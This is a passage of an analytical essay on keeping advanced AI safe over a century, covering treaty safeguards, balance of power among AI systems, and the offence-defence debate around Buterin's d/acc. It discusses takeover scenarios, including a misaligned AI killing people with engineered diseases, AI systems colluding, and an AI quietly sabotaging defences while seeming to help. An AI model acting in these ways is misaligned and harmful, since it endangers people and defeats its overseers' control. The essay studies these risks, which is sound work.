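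Combining the records of many treaties would help less than it seems to, because one event can damage several of them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to the suspension of New START, contributed to the failure of the 2022 NPT conference and ended American talks with Russia on nuclear stability. The Federation of American Scientists observes that Russia and China no longer treat arms control as separate from their other disputes with the United States. An AI agreement would therefore have to survive every serious dispute between its main members, including those unrelated to AI.

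Some agreements do last. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force, largely because the United States and Canada stopped wanting to fight each other. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, describes a similar change behind the nuclear reductions from the 1980s onwards. Governments decided that they could be secure with fewer weapons, then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. She also points to the informal norm against using nuclear weapons, which no country has broken since 1945. An AI treaty would be much easier to sustain if governments came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves rather than a prize.

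Even a treaty as durable as the NPT might not be good enough for AI. The world has so far survived four countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but it might not survive four covert superintelligence projects. Nuclear inspectors have also been looking for much the same materials since the 1950s, whereas AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller amounts of compute.

### Safeguards against abuse and collapse

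Countries could inspect one another without creating a central authority. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, the two governments exchanged data, and a joint commission handled disputes. There was no regulator to capture, but either side could end the inspections by refusing entry. The method also becomes unwieldy as more countries join, because ten countries form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. In practice, most countries would have to rely on inspections by the major powers, and they would have no protection if those powers agreed to ignore each other's violations.

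Divided keys would prevent the authority from taking drastic action, such as shutting down a data centre, unless several independent parties agreed. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 10% chance of supporting an abusive request and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one, independently of the others.

| Consents needed | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a justified request fails |
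|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts only if the key-holders are independent. If three of them always vote together, the chance of abuse rises from 0.9% to 10%. Major powers also tend to insist on a veto, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, which moves the system towards the bottom row.

The rule for what happens when the key-holders cannot agree also matters. If chips ran until the key-holders voted to stop them, a deadlock would protect a violator. Requiring regular permission to keep chips running would be safer against a breakout, but a deadlock would eventually stop everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks that depend on AI. That would give key-holders a powerful means of blackmail.

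Monitoring that reveals only whether members are complying would make it harder to use the information for other ends. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while the host kept them covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Baker and colleagues describe a guarded building that would similarly reveal little more than a verdict on training runs. But a verdict alone may not persuade other governments to impose sanctions, since they would want to see the evidence. The system could also miss violations that its designers had not thought of. And if one member controlled the software, it could change what the system looked for, so changes would also need to require keys divided among members.

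A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. This is the most direct protection against a mistaken rule, but it can also end a good one. New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the US and Russian presidents agreed to it two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Before the final expiry, Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the offer.

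Frequent renewal votes are risky over a century. If members vote every five years and each vote has a 95% chance of success, an agreement has a 36% chance of lasting the century. For a 90% chance, each vote would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. With votes every 25 years, a 95% success rate would give an 81% chance of lasting the century, but a mistaken rule could stay in place for 25 years. The NPT's members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

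Governments could also set different expiry rules for different parts of an agreement. The ban on dangerous training could continue until a large majority voted to repeal it, while the authority's most intrusive powers could expire every few years unless renewed. A government that wanted to end those powers could then argue against them without reopening the whole ban. The danger is that the powers would lapse and leave a ban without inspections, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

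None of these measures would stop the inspectors from slowly becoming incompetent. Governments could check for this by hiding some chips and seeing whether the inspectors found them. In 2015, according to press reports, undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Regular tests would reveal such a problem early, but they would help only if governments still cared enough to act on the results. Some proposals would have AI systems maintain the institution so that it depended less on human will, but much of the risk would then depend on whether those systems were aligned.

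## What a stable balance of power among AI systems requires

Campbell and Burns observe in *Balance of Power* that the term "balance of power" has been more useful in political argument than in analysis, because it mixes a description of how things are with a view of how they ought to be. A strategy that has to work for a century needs a more exact definition.

### What makes a balance stable

Several developers might be equally powerful for a while by luck, but their balance is stable only if, after a shock, it returns to a state in which nobody can dominate. The shock might be a breakthrough by one developer, the theft of a model or a merger.

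*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines the "basin of attraction" of an equilibrium as the set of starting points from which a system moves towards it. A marble in a bowl rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over the rim. If a shock pushes a balance of power out of its basin, one party dominates, and nobody may be able to reverse that. The basin therefore has to be wide enough for the largest shock in the whole period, not just a typical one.

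The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that states push the system back towards balance without anyone planning it. He saw power mainly as a means to security, whereas the earlier realist Hans Morgenthau, as Waltz notes in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, had treated it as an end in itself. In Waltz's account, states that want to survive will resist whoever becomes threateningly strong, by forming alliances, arming themselves and copying the leader's methods.

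Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested this theory on eight cases from outside modern Europe, including the ancient Middle East, India and China. One state repeatedly came to dominate. Threatened states often left the fighting to others or joined the stronger side for a share of the gains. They were also unsure which rival was the real danger, and the rising power could buy them off one at a time. In China, the state of Qin broke up the alliances against it and then conquered all six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE.

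AI developers would face the same temptations. Each would prefer to leave others to confront a dangerous project, and a leading developer could offer the others access to its best models in return for staying out of a confrontation. Powers at Europe's edges, notably Russia and later the United States, also helped maintain the balance there, but a worldwide contest between AI powers would have no outsiders to play that role.

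### A few rivals or very many

A balance of power among a handful of AI systems would work differently from one among millions. With only a handful, each system can monitor every other, and the outcome depends on alliances, threats and bargains. A leading system that could beat any single rival might still lose to all of them acting together.

With millions of independent systems, the outcome would depend more on laws, markets and which systems multiply fastest. People could learn from a bad system and replace it, because no single system would matter much. But systems that devoted everything to their own growth would gradually outnumber those that used some of their resources to help people. Aligned systems could lose influence this way even if nobody attacked them.

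The balance-of-power strategy usually assumes a handful of distinct AI systems, because few developers can afford to train a leading model. A million copies of five models would provide little more balance than five systems, because copies of a model share its goals and flaws.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on a balance of power among a handful of systems has five premises:

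1. Several AI systems reach similar capability, so none can overpower the rest.
2. Enough of them are aligned.
3. They can detect a dangerous newcomer in time.
4. Together they can stop it.
5. They go on doing so for as long as the danger lasts.

If all five are true, dangerous AI can appear without causing a catastrophe, and no central authority is needed. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%.

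Detecting a newcomer would take much of the same work as enforcing a ban, such as searching for hidden data centres, although each power could do its own searching. Whether the group could then stop the newcomer depends largely on the offence-defence balance. Both tasks depend on the premises about similar capability and alignment, because without them there is no trustworthy group to detect or stop a newcomer.

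### How close the rivals have to be

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what determines whether one superintelligence or several emerge, a question they call the polarity problem. Their simplest model has two AI systems, a leader and a follower, each seeking power for itself. The leader prepares an attack that will permanently disable the follower unless the follower completes a defence first.

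Let *L* be the follower's lag, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack and *D* the time needed to prepare a defence. Let *T* be the takeoff time, which runs from a system's creation until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader can attack at time *T* + *A*. The follower's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. A single winner emerges if the attack comes first:

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

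The follower starts late, so it can stop the leader's attack only if its delay plus the time it needs to defend is less than the time the leader needs to attack. The leader wins if either the delay or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack takes about 30 days, the defence about 3 and the lag is about 15. The defence is therefore ready after about 18 days, and allowing for some uncertainty in all three numbers, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. If the lag were 27 days, the odds would be even. In another example, someone who expects a lag of months but attack and defence times of days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. They don't offer that figure as a forecast, but they argue provisionally that attack will be quicker than defence and that the lag will be longer than the attack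 time. Either would be enough to produce a single winner.

A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at *V*, leaving the follower alone at *N* and a failed attack at *F*. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is greater than (*N* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*). If *V* is 100, *N* is 60 and *F* is 0, it needs a chance above 60%. If failure does it little harm, so that *F* is 50, a chance above 20% is enough. Severe retaliation for a failed attack therefore protects the follower even if its defences are poor.

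More rivals also discourage an attack, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all four is 41%. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to hold back, since another system may already be preparing to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making each system more uncertain about its rivals' capabilities.

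This advice is risky. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats uncertainty about the balance of power as a danger, because it makes each side fear that the other is about to overtake it. The disagreement comes from an assumption about bargaining. If rivals can make deals and keep them, knowing one another's strength helps them avoid a pointless fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AI systems they describe cannot do this, because a leader that had extracted concessions would still gain by attacking later. Secrecy would also make it harder for a group of AI powers to detect a dangerous newcomer, so relying on it would weaken the third premise of the case for a balance.

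The AI systems in the model seek power for themselves, whereas an aligned system would attack only if the people it answers to wanted it to. Alignment could therefore preserve a balance of power even when a first strike would succeed, as long as those people did not want to conquer anyone. If they did, they would face much the same calculation as the leader in the model.

### How a fast intelligence explosion would end the balance

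Takeoff time cancels out of the model, so a fast takeoff makes no difference to its result. It cancels only because the model treats an attack as a matter of timing and ignores how much more capable the leader is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the result may fail if relative capability matters.

Bostrom argues that a project with a short lead could get far ahead of its rival. In his example, each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months early, it has strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drives most of its own improvement.

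The gap depends on how many times capability doubles during the lead. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. The table assumes a six-month lead. "Capability" is used loosely here and could mean, for example, the amount of research a system can do in a day.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage over a follower six months behind |
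|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

If followers could add their strength together, four equal followers could match a leader four times as capable as each of them. If the leader were six months ahead, they would fall short once capability doubled faster than every three months. Recruiting more followers would not help much, because doubling their number would make up for only one more doubling of the leader's advantage. Even the assumption that their strength adds up is generous, since four weaker systems may be unable to solve a problem that one stronger system can.

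A very fast intelligence explosion may not happen. If each improved model takes three to six months to train, a leader that is six months ahead has time for only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals begin the same process. New chips and power stations take even longer to build. The danger would be greater if an AI system could improve without retraining, for example by writing better software around the same model.

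For the balance to last, rivals must improve at similar speeds as well as start with similar capability, because even a small lead can grow if success brings in money, chips and talent. A leader that gained a decisive strategic advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that the feedback between success and resources could rapidly change the balance between states, and suggests that security features in chips could help states to assure one another that their AI projects will not upset it.

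### How a merger would end it

Similar developers can also combine. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the world's AI compute. If two merge, the other three still have 60% between them. If three merge, the remaining two have only 40% and can no longer match the merged project. A country that was home to four of the five could create an even larger imbalance by nationalising all four.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon end with a single power. In the hopeful ones, the government works closely with its AI companies or nationalises them, and in the bad ones a single AI system escapes control. Merging companies may look attractive in a crisis because it ends the race between them and lets them pool their safety work. The government might promise to separate them later, but keeping that promise would mean giving up the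 power it had gained.

Competition law could block an ordinary merger, though probably not one the government wanted. If developers were spread across several countries, they would be harder to merge. But they would also find it harder to cooperate against a newcomer, and a merger within one country could still frighten the rest.

### How many systems have to be aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single superintelligence wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of superintelligences, about 10% would be on humanity's side, and humanity might survive as part of a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one, unless the systems are likely to fight long wars in which people become "civilian casualties".

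The weak point is what the other 90% would do. Smaller states usually influence coalitions because larger states need their votes, bases or trade. A misaligned majority might need nothing from the aligned minority and could agree to divide the world without it. If there were only a few systems, there might be no aligned minority. With five systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 41%.

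In a hypothetical example with five AI systems, each has the same assumed probability of being aligned, independently of the others. The probability of a safe outcome depends heavily on how many of the five must be aligned for the outcome to be safe.

| Chance that each system is aligned | Safe with a single system | One of five is enough | Three of five needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
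| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

If each system independently has a 60% chance of being aligned, five systems are far safer than one if a single aligned system can protect everybody, somewhat safer if a majority has to be aligned, and far more dangerous if one misaligned system can ruin everything. If each system's chance is 40%, five systems that need an aligned majority have a 32% chance of being safe, compared with 40% for a single system. The break-even point is 50%, below which adding systems makes an aligned majority less likely. With a thousand independent systems, a majority would almost certainly be aligned at 60% and misaligned at 40%.

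The gains also depend on independence between the systems' chances of being aligned. If each system had a 60% chance but all five developers used the same method, so that their systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of safety would be 60%, the same as with one system, however many aligned systems were needed. If all five had to be aligned, full correlation would help, raising the chance of safety from 8% to 60%.

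Which column applies depends on how much damage one misaligned system can do before the others stop it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole group, which would put the world in or near the last column. The paper's proofs cover only one AI system and one human, so its claim about groups of AI systems is unproven.

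If developers replace their systems every year and must align each generation afresh, the yearly chances of success multiply. Suppose a majority of the five must be aligned every time. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the group has a 42% chance of getting through 100 generations. If each has a 99% chance, the group has a 99.9% chance, compared with 37% for a single system of the same reliability. A balance is therefore most valuable once alignment already works well, and it does little to make up for alignment that mostly fails. The 99.9% figure would fall sharply if even a small share of the failures affected all the systems together.

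The alignment requirement can also conflict with the requirement that systems be similarly capable. If alignment takes extra work, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. If capability doubles every three months, a three-month delay for safety leaves the careful developer's system half as capable as its rival's. Three aligned systems might then be unable to restrain two misaligned ones, so the aligned systems' share of total power matters as well as their number.

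### Europe before 1914

No state dominated Europe for 99 years after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. The great powers fought several wars, but none of these wars drew in all of them. Germany's unification in 1871 was a large shock, and the other powers responded much as Waltz's theory predicts. France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

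The same alliances helped spread a local crisis. A Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and less than six weeks later five of Europe's six great powers were at war. Germany's generals expected Russia's military reforms to be complete by about 1917 and thought their chances of winning would only get worse. Their war plan also required defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, so waiting seemed dangerous. Historians still argue over how much each of these causes mattered.

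The balance kept Germany from dominating Europe, but through a war that killed more than 15 million people. Kaufman and colleagues stress that a theory about whether one state will dominate is different from a theory about whether there will be peace. AI powers could similarly prevent anyone from dominating and still destroy much of what they were protecting. A developer that expected its rival to pull ahead next year would have the same reason to act early that Germany's generals thought they had.

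### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never fought a full-scale war with each other. Their arsenals did not have to be equal, because each side could survive a first strike with enough weapons to retaliate. Britain and France have a few hundred warheads each and Russia has thousands, but a few hundred are enough to do enormous damage to any country that attacks either of them. This kind of balance can survive large shocks, because having more warheads does not give a country a safe way to win.

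Nuclear deterrence has come close to failing by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

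Like the NPT's survival, 77 years without a nuclear war between the two countries is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, they would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding war for that long. In both 1962 and 1983, the outcome may have depended on an individual who had time to doubt what he was seeing. An AI race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and that would leave less time for doubt.

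### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a balance based on threats to attack a rival's AI projects could be highly unstable, because AI progress has no threshold as unmistakable as a nuclear attack that each side could threaten to punish. Neither side would know when the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and intelligence reports would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike.

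Retaliation is also less certain with AI than with nuclear weapons. A submarine can fire its missiles after its home country has been destroyed, but an AI developer whose data centres have stopped working may have nothing left to strike back with. It could secretly keep copies of its models, but it would also need hidden chips to run them, and those would look to everyone else like a covert project.

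Deterrence also depends on the opponent having something to lose. A government has cities and citizens, but a small group with a stolen model, or a misaligned system that can copy itself elsewhere, may have nothing the balancing powers can threaten. Those powers would have to stop such an opponent physically, which nuclear deterrence has never required.

A balance of power among AI developers with enough chips could recover quickly from a breakthrough by one of them. The others could copy the method within months, or a stolen model within days, whereas the Soviet Union took four years and needed huge factories to match the first American atomic bomb. The same ease of copying would also help a dangerous newcomer that had enough chips.

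Nuclear weapons might also preserve the balance between states despite a large gap in AI capability, because a nuclear-armed country that fell behind could threaten to retaliate if the leading country tried to conquer it. That protection would last only until the leading country's AI found a way to disable or intercept the weapons. A government that expected this to happen soon would have a reason to use its threat early.

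## Whether defence can keep up with attack

The powers in a balance would have to stop any newcomer they could not deter, for as long as people could build dangerous AI. How hard that would be depends on the offence-defence balance. Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies the term to a contest between hostile or misaligned AI systems and systems that obey their owners, where both are strong enough to take over the world. Attackers often have the advantage because they need to succeed at only one of the many weak points a defender has to protect.

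This advantage grows over time. If ten groups a year make a serious attempt at a catastrophic attack, the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping every attempt for a century only if each one has about a 0.01% chance of success.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* says the most important misconception about the offence-defence balance is that there is only one. Defence could be easy against hackers and hard against pathogens. Several imperfect defences can work well together if an attack has to get past all of them. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only 0.1%. But the Existential Risks Observatory points out that success in every other domain does not help if attackers can win in one and that is enough to take over. An attacker with several possible routes will choose the one with the weakest defences.

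### Buterin's programme

Vitalik Buterin thinks people can shift the balance towards defence. His programme, which he calls "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, and to prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains protected it. Where defence is hard, he expects constant conflict and eventually rule by the strongest.

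Some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when attack has the advantage, and *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* observes that the most powerful states have tended to control more and more territory. This is some evidence that the balance has shifted towards attack, but states may also have grown because they became better at collecting taxes and governing distant provinces.

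In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies his programme to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published three months earlier. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. It secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

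Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI in it becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters. The defences need not be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

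### Biological attack

Buterin proposes defending against airborne disease with better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. Sensors that read the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed.

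In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects, with each patient infecting 18 others. Reducing transmission 18-fold would lower that number to one, at which point the outbreak would stop growing. A tenfold reduction would lower it to 1.8, and the plague would still spread, but far more slowly. In the fifth round of infection, one original case would lead to about 19 new cases instead of 1.9 million, leaving much more time to make a vaccine.

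These figures depend on nearly everyone having the equipment. If half of all infections happened in places without clean air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold, and each patient would infect 2.5 others even with the other two measures fully in place.

The campaign group PauseAI makes the opposing case in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, on the grounds that a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. This objection is weaker against air filters, which work against an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Rob Wiblin raised a broader difficulty when he interviewed Buterin, which is that nobody can rewrite the human body the way programmers can rewrite faulty software. An attacker who finds a new weakness in the body may therefore be able to exploit it for years.

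Buterin accepts that his measures do not cover some threats, including mosquito-sized drones and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which the immune system might not recognise). He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario. That is somewhat reassuring if the attacker is an AI that wants to win safely, but a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would not need a clean victory.

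### Computer security

Buterin expects defence to win eventually in computer security, and admits he is more optimistic than most experts. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. His stronger argument is that if everybody has an excellent AI bug finder, developers can run it before they release their code, and attackers who run it afterwards will find little. Some flaws would survive because programmers misjudged what people wanted the software to do, or because companies did not bother to secure unimportant programs. He thinks neither exception applies to systems that keep people alive.

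The argument depends on who gets the bug finder first. Buterin accepts that if only attackers had one, they would find many flaws. Old equipment is also a problem, since its makers may have closed down or stopped issuing updates.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a mistake by an agent rewriting a bank's payment system could halt the bank's business. But software makers had issued patches at a record rate since June, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

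The record patching fits Buterin's prediction. But a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw is. If half of the remaining owners installed a patch each week, about 6% of computers would still be exposed after four weeks. The absence of a rise in attacks is encouraging, but it may not last, and victims may not have noticed some attacks.

Better code would still leave other ways in, because even perfect software would admit anyone who had the right password. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations. According to Martin, most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

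### Persuasion and military force

People also have to want to defend themselves. An AI might persuade them that there was no threat, or that anyone preparing for one was a criminal. Buterin proposes a less uniform online world and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader. It would take a long time for everyone to adopt these assistants, but he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

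In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that nobody in the scenario can supply such an assistant. The American and Chinese projects have both raced ahead without solving alignment, and no other company has an AI nearly as capable. American leaders would not trust a Chinese assistant anyway. The objection is convincing for that scenario, but it assumes that alignment has failed everywhere. A balance of power already requires several aligned systems, and one of them could advise people another was trying to deceive.

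Military force is harder to defend against. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures might prevent Consensus-1 from winning in a single blow, and accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But even if nobody could hack its power grid, France would survive only if it defeated an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

Buterin hopes that local authorities will control their own police and defences, so that no single AI can command them all. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, doubts that American police forces could resist the national military. He suggests that the military might use AI from several companies, but warns that all these systems could be misaligned and might work together.

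Military force, by contrast, favours the established powers against a newcomer. A small group would find it hard to build thousands of drones without anyone noticing the factory, though it might try to take over somebody else's.

### Who would build the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that people will build defences in time. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post before he had read Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions when chatbots began encouraging them. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

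Buterin had made much the same complaint to 80,000 Hours, saying that many useful protections against disease were still not happening, though they would need no authoritarian measures and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. One of the measures he proposes is to make the owner or operator of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over in the course of causing a catastrophe. This could push power companies and laboratories to improve their security in advance, especially if insurers demanded it. But liability would not deter a company that expects a catastrophe to leave nobody to sue it, and Buterin concedes that it would not restrain armies.

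The alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that, in the scenario, AI systems would design the defences, and the best of these systems all belong to the same hostile coalition. They could fail to develop a defence that would have stopped them, or produce a poor version. He also expects a superintelligence to find a better method of attack than any that people can list and prepare for. He concludes that Buterin's plan needs many more independent AI powers than the scenario has, and that even hundreds of companies might not be enough if they all trained their systems on similar data with similar methods.

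Tom Davidson thinks people could catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could conspicuously fund many defensive projects and leave out only those that would work. The staff would disagree about whether this was sabotage or an honest difference of opinion. He accepts that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences.

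Davidson's test would work best for defences that people already understand, such as air filters. It would be much weaker where only the AI could judge whether an idea was good. This is a reason to build well-understood defences early, before anybody has to rely on a superintelligence to design them.

### Whether a six-month lag matters

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could counter any particular attack, such as a biological one. But he fears that a rival six months behind would lose, because the stronger system might sabotage the weaker one's defences or think of a strategy it had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had an aligned system. He doubts this will happen, because he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company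 by more than three months.

Davidson answers that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag "seems fine". But this also depends on how long the defence takes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defence combined. If the attack needs three years of factory building and the defence takes one year, a follower six months behind is ready with 18 months to spare. If the defence means refitting buildings worldwide and also takes three years, the follower is ready six months too late.

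Slow construction therefore helps the defender only when the attacker has more to build than the defender. A robot army probably requires more construction than the means of sabotaging it. A pathogen or a cyberattack may require very little, while protecting everyone against it could take years. Defences installed before either AI exists avoid this problem.

If Davidson is right, the world might be safe even if the only developer to solve alignment was not in the lead. He sees this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into a single project. Buterin's defences also depend on rivals staying close, and in the interview he questioned whether they would after a sudden breakthrough.

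### Armour or pursuit

Buterin argues that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He criticises discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis for assuming that the only solution is a dominant power with universal surveillance. He thinks universal surveillance could not work without such a power, because each state would see another's surveillance as a threat and respond to it. A powerful AI could also take over a central security system and use it to attack.

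These are good reasons to avoid a system that one state imposes on the rest. They are less persuasive against inspections that states agree to and carry out on one another, which can reduce the suspicion he describes. An AI could take over either kind of system, although there would be much less for it to take over if inspectors only counted chips.

Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but says it is not possible against every threat. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He puts superintelligence in the same category, and says that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AI systems but not in the most powerful ones. He also opposes a single dominant power, and favours international regulation by something closer to the UN Security Council. He thinks this could work even though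 he expects attack to beat defence.

Buterin also wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, so the two men are closer than their metaphors suggest. *d/acc* describes industrial AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a fresh authorisation every week. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold it and cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Each authorisation would cover every device, so the bodies could not favour one country, but they also could not shut down a single violator without shutting down everyone else. The scheme could give the world more time in a crisis, but it is poorly suited to dealing with one newcomer after another.

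### The newcomer

Buterin's chip scheme would exempt consumer hardware. But he told 80,000 Hours that, given unlimited time, "even a laptop" will be able to run a superintelligence. Once that happened, the established powers would have to rely on their defences or start monitoring private computers.

The established powers would have a large head start. If the newcomer's AI were ten years behind theirs, they would have had ten years to study similar systems and prepare for whatever those could do. This is probably the best argument that a balance of power could cope with newcomers. But a head start helps only against threats that have an affordable defence, and only if people put that defence in place in time.

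The law could also hold defenders back. The Existential Risks Observatory notes that an AI working for a company or government has to obey the law, whereas a hostile one can steal money, break into servers and manipulate people. A defending AI might be unable to act until the hostile AI had broken a law, and even then it might need permission from the police or another country. Defenders have some advantages, such as public trust, legitimate funding and help from the authorities. Governments could give them wider powers, but those powers would themselves endanger the public.

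Seth Herd, who wrote the essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is more pessimistic. Commenting on the Observatory's post, he argued that defences of this kind might work against roughly human-level AI but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. They would therefore improve safety for only months or years. He thinks the only workable long-term strategies are probably to stop such AI from spreading or to let somebody benevolent take control.

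Herd considers existing nuclear weapons the biggest risk, and recommends Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* on defending against it. An attacker might need only to deceive one government into firing its weapons, without having to build any or defeat the armies that own them. Once the missiles were launched, the AI powers' superior resources would be little help. Better safeguards on launch decisions would reduce this risk without any monitoring of AI.

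The Observatory replied to Herd that people disagree about the balance partly because they imagine different attackers, from a roughly human-level system to a vastly superhuman one. It concluded that both outcomes remain possible, and that a world with many AI powers could face an existential threat even if everyone knew how to align AI. Herd's conclusion is too strong if the newcomer stays far behind the established powers and has to use methods they understand. It is much more plausible if the newcomer could rapidly improve itself in secret, because the powers might then lose their head start before they noticed.

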